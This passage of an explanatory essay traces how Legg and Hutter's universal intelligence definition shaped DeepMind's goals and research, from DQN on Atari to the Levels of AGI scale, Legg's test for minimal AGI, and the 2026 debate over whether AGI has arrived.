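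The company's early website said more specifically that DeepMind combined the best techniques from machine learning and systems neuroscience to build "general-purpose learning algorithms". That aim is close to Legg and Hutter's, since a general-purpose algorithm does well in a wide range of environments. The method came from Hassabis, who gave a talk called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI" at the Singularity Summit in August 2010.

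Hassabis had found in his own research that people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region known for its role in memory, also struggle to imagine new experiences. In Pan's summary, he took this as a hint that an intelligent machine should be able to simulate possible futures as well as recognise patterns. AIXI also plans by considering possible futures, so similar ideas had come separately from theory and neuroscience.

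Games were a third influence. Hassabis was a chess master at 13 and helped program the bestselling game *Theme Park* as a teenager. In a book of interviews with AI researchers (O'Reilly, *Chapter 8. DEMIS HASSABIS*), he called games "just our training domain" for algorithms meant for real-world problems.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (available as Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*), Legg was modest about what his definition had achieved. He said the work had clarified the nature of intelligence "in my own mind", as the ability to perform well in lots of different domains, but he didn't say that it had given DeepMind its goal.

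### One method for forty-nine games

The Atari research is better evidence than anyone's recollections. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) on seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console. The network received only the screen images and the changes in score, without the rules or any indication of which moving shape it controlled. Mnih and colleagues used the same design and almost the same settings for every game, but trained a new network for each one.

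DQN beat earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. In the last column below, random play counts as 0% and the human's score as 100%.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human | DQN relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
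| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

Mnih and a larger team, which included Legg, Hassabis and Joel Veness, extended the work to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They had tuned the settings on only five of them. DQN reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the 49, and beat the best earlier learning methods on 43. It scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb down ladders, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key before earning any points. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so DQN had no reward to learn from.

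The 2015 paper contains the clearest link to universal intelligence. Mnih and colleagues write that they wanted a single algorithm that could develop a wide range of skills. They call this a central goal of general artificial intelligence and cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 article. Marc Bellemare, Veness and two colleagues at the University of Alberta had released the software that connected programs to the games, the Arcade Learning Environment. The paper that introduced it also cites Legg and Hutter's work, listing Hutter's book and Legg's thesis in its opening paragraph.

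These citations show that the researchers saw the games as a step towards the kind of generality Legg and Hutter had defined. They are weaker evidence that the definition led anyone to choose the games, especially as Legg and Veness were co-authors. Researchers at Alberta were also working on Atari games before DeepMind took them up. Yavar Naddaf, who helped create the Arcade Learning Environment, wrote a master's thesis there on game-playing agents in 2010.

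DeepMind also had a test that followed the definition much more closely, AIQ, which Legg and Veness had published in 2011. But the company became known for its work on Atari games. The games were a reasonable choice because anyone can see what a program is doing when it plays Breakout, and because they require an agent to make sense of images, whereas the standard version of AIQ has only five possible observations. Still, the choice suggests that DeepMind used the definition as a general guide and not as a measure of its progress.

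Testing on the 49 games differs from Υ in several ways. People designed the games for other people to enjoy, so they leave out most of what a random program might do. Every game counts equally, however complex it is. DQN was also scored only after training on 50 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of play, while the human tester practised for about two hours. Υ includes the reward an agent collects while it is still learning, so such a slow start would lower its score in most environments.

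Training a separate network for each game is closer to Legg and Hutter's definition than it seems, because their agents also start afresh in each environment. In their terms, the agent is the whole learning procedure, and each trained network holds what that procedure learned in one game.

### The colleagues who followed

Several people from Legg's and Hutter's circles joined DeepMind. Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra, who wrote the 2013 Atari paper with five others, had worked under Jürgen Schmidhuber at IDSIA, the institute where Legg did his doctorate. Veness had built the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI with Hutter, and AIQ with Legg. Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Jan Leike, who had each proved important results about AIXI's limits, came later, and Hutter himself joined in 2019.

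DeepMind had set its goal before most of them arrived, so their hiring is better seen as a result of Legg's interests than as a cause of the company's. Their hiring did keep research on the theory going at DeepMind, where researchers trained networks on random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction, for example. But this was a small part of DeepMind's work. In the interview with Patel, Legg said that the company had "hundreds and hundreds and hundreds of PhDs" working on many different projects, including fusion reactors and weather forecasting.

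David Silver had worked on the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI, which would put him in Hutter's circle, but his friendship with Hassabis and his training under Richard Sutton would explain his role at DeepMind even if he had never heard of AIXI. He and Hassabis had been friends at Cambridge and partners in Elixir Studios, a games company that closed in 2005. According to Pan's summary, Silver turned to reinforcement learning in 2004 after reading the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, then moved to Alberta to do his doctorate with Sutton. DeepMind's team had managed only a few of the easier Atari games before Silver came to help, according to millicosm.

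### "Reward is enough"

Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, all then at DeepMind, published *Reward is enough* in 2021. They proposed that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as serving one purpose, maximising reward. One of their examples is a squirrel trying to get as much food as possible. It has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its stores and keep other squirrels from finding them, but it doesn't need a separate goal for each skill.

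Legg and Hutter had made a similar argument when they declined to list reasoning, planning and other abilities in their definition.

Υ is a definition of intelligence and doesn't specify how an agent might come to score highly, whereas Silver and colleagues predicted that a powerful enough learner trying to maximise reward in a rich environment would develop intelligence. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, for instance if the learning took far too long, and they offered no guarantee about how much experience the learner would need. They also thought that a single complex environment might be enough to produce general intelligence, while Legg and Hutter's measure adds up results from infinitely many environments, most of which are nothing like ours.

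*Reward is enough* shows that some of DeepMind's leading researchers thought about intelligence much as Legg did. But Sutton had argued for years that every goal can be expressed as reward, so he is a more likely source for the paper than Legg or Hutter. The two traditions are also hard to separate, because Legg and Hutter took their model of agent, environment and reward from reinforcement learning.

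### Where the algorithms came from

None of DQN's main components came from the definition or from AIXI. DQN combined Q-learning, a method from 1989, with a type of neural network developed for recognising images. It also used experience replay, in which the system stores its past experiences and trains on a random selection of them, so that it doesn't learn only from whatever has just happened. Mnih and colleagues called replay biologically inspired and compared it to how the hippocampus seems to replay recent experiences during rest. Researchers had used replay in reinforcement learning since the early 1990s, but the comparison is one that a neuroscientist like Hassabis would find natural.

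A later DeepMind system, MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2019, looks more like AIXI. It learned to play chess, Go, the Japanese game shogi and 57 Atari games without being given their rules. It did this by learning to predict what would follow from its moves and using these predictions to plan. AIXI also separates prediction from planning. But MuZero grew out of DeepMind's earlier board-game programs, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and used a form of the tree search that was already standard in computer Go. It also learned to predict only what it needed for planning, such as rewards and promising moves, whereas AIXI predicts everything it will observe.

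Language models are a better test of whether DeepMind took its methods from the theory. AIXI is a sequence predictor with planning added, so a company that followed the theory should have been quick to invest in predicting text, but OpenAI was quicker. According to the LessWrong review, in about 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve with more data and computation, and fell behind for a while as a result.

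Legg told Patel that developments in language models were "very aligned" with his thesis. He said that an extremely good sequence predictor already solves much of the problem, and that you can build a general agent by adding search and a reward signal. He thought language models of the time lacked search. His example of search was AlphaGo's move 37 in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The program estimated that a human was unlikely to play the move, but its search found it to be very good. Legg's connection between the theory and current systems is reasonable, but he made it after the models had succeeded, and the theory doesn't seem to have led DeepMind to build them first.

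This evidence suggests that Legg and Hutter's definition gave DeepMind a clear way to state its goal and some of the vocabulary for discussing it. Hassabis was still using the distinction between general and universal intelligence in his exchange with Yann LeCun in 2025. Without Legg, the company would probably still have tried to build general agents, because Hassabis already wanted to and reinforcement learning offered methods that were not specific to one task. But it might have had more trouble explaining what "general" meant.

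DeepMind didn't pursue this target in all its work, either. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is one of its greatest successes and does only one kind of task. Legg told Patel that systems like it were not really contributing to AGI, and that the company pursued them because they were opportunities to do something significant.

### From all environments to human abilities

Legg has moved away from Υ as a target. He told Patel that the choice of reference machine had always been an unresolved problem. If someone has to choose, he thought, the natural choice is a machine that emphasises environments like ours, and the natural standard is human intelligence. He reasoned that we know human intelligence is possible, because it exists, and we know it is powerful and that machines with the same abilities would transform the economy.

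Hassabis gives the first of these reasons too. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, he said that DeepMind had always defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. Legg adopted the same standard partly because his own standard had a gap.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the human standard into a scale. They rated systems separately on how well they perform and on how general they are:

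| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
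| 5. Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none |

To reach a level in the last column, a system has to perform that well on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues did not propose a specific set of tasks to test this.

The newer scale keeps some of Legg's earlier thinking. Morris and colleagues write that AGI should be defined "in terms of capabilities rather than processes", which the blog Zbigatron singles out as an important step. Υ likewise ignores how an agent works inside. But Υ combines performance and generality in one number, so Deep Blue scores almost nothing despite its strength at chess. The newer scale puts Deep Blue near the top of the narrow column and leaves it out of the general one. This describes Deep Blue more informatively, but it gives up the single ranking of all agents that Legg and Hutter wanted.

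By December 2025 Legg was using a simpler scale with three stages. StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, a summary of his interview with the broadcaster Hannah Fry, quotes his definition of the first, "minimal AGI", as a machine that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". The second, full AGI, would cover the whole range of human cognition, including things only exceptional people can do, such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. The third, superintelligence, would go beyond that. The Decoder reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

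Legg's test for minimal AGI has two parts. The machine first has to match typical human performance on a broad set of tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for an ordinary cognitive task that it fails. If they can't find one, Legg would accept that it had passed. Legg and Hutter had warned against defining intelligence by a fixed list of tests, because someone could build a machine to pass them. The months of searching make it much harder to pass that way.

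### What the human standard gains and loses

The obvious advantage of a test based on human abilities is that people can carry it out. Nobody can compute Υ, and nobody knows how a person would score on it. With a test of human abilities, people's results are easy to measure and serve as a reference. The test also shows what work a machine could do, which employers and governments care about.

The human standard removes the arbitrary choice of reference machine, but someone then has to decide which tasks count as typical, which people to test, and how much time and help to give them. These are ordinary problems in test design, and most people would find them easier to argue about than the choice between two universal Turing machines.

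Legg gives up neutrality between people and other possible minds, which had been a main reason for developing the formula. In 2007 he and Hutter criticised the Turing test for measuring humanness, and IQ for comparing a person with other people. Both objections apply to minimal AGI. Ben Goertzel, who named his book *Artificial General Intelligence* at Legg's suggestion, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that he still considers the human level "an arbitrary point". Υ would also distinguish between two systems that are both better than every person. A scale based on people would put both at its highest level, even if one was as far above the other as we are above mice.

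The two approaches also treat weaknesses differently. Υ is a weighted sum, so an agent can make up for failure in one environment with success in others. Legg's test for minimal AGI depends more on the agent's worst results, because a single clear gap is enough to fail. DQN's results on its first seven games show how much this matters. It beat the human player on average, with about 143% relative to the human, mainly because it did so well at Breakout. Yet it lost on four of the games, and on three of those four it managed little more than a tenth of the human's lead over random play.

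The minimum is the better rule for deciding whether a machine could do whatever a typical person can. It is a poor guide to how powerful or dangerous a machine is, because strengths matter more than gaps when judging risk. A system could be far better than any person at mathematics and still not qualify as minimal AGI because it couldn't follow a video, one of the gaps Legg saw in the models of 2023.

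Legg has suggested that the human standard could be a special case of the formula, in which the reference machine gives more weight to environments like ours. That would account for the change in which tasks count. It wouldn't explain why minimal AGI depends on an agent's weakest result when Υ adds up all its results, or why matching people should be the threshold, so minimal AGI differs from Υ in more than its weights.

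### Has AGI arrived?

The choice of definition became a public dispute in September 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". He suggested that people might one day look back on the release as the start of an era. Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Brockman did not say Astra had passed any test for AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived.

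Legg disagreed with both of them in an interview with the *Financial Times*. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, he said it was too early to declare that AGI had been achieved. He also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. This second objection is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on accepting Legg's definition of AGI.

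The interview coincided with the launch of the DeepMind Institute on 16 September. The institute publishes essays on AGI and its effects on society. Legg is its managing editor and directs it with Hassabis, now DeepMind's chair, and James Manyika of Google. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that they want to make complex research accessible to the public and encourage debate. The institute warns readers not to take its essays as Google's official view.

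In their opening essay, the three directors define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, they say that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but that they expect those gaps to close soon. Because it requires all of these capabilities, their definition is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI, so a machine could pass his test for minimal AGI and still fall short of his institute's definition.

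Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, disagrees that AGI is still to come. He told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language", meaning the first large language models. He argues that these were already general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, even though they did many of them badly. Morris and colleagues had similarly classed ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI. Much of the disagreement is about how well a general system has to perform to count as AGI, and better measurements wouldn't settle that.

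Agüera y Arcas also questions whether AGI has to be a single system. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), one of the institute's essays, suggests that it may instead arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. The old formula would still apply, because a thousand cooperating programs can count as one agent with a single Υ. A test based on what a typical person can do would need rules about how many machines may work on each task, and for how long.

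Legg's forecast had hardly changed. In September 2026 he still gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, although he described progress as "very, very fast" and thought it worth considering a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of the most advanced models. Hassabis had said in August that he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.
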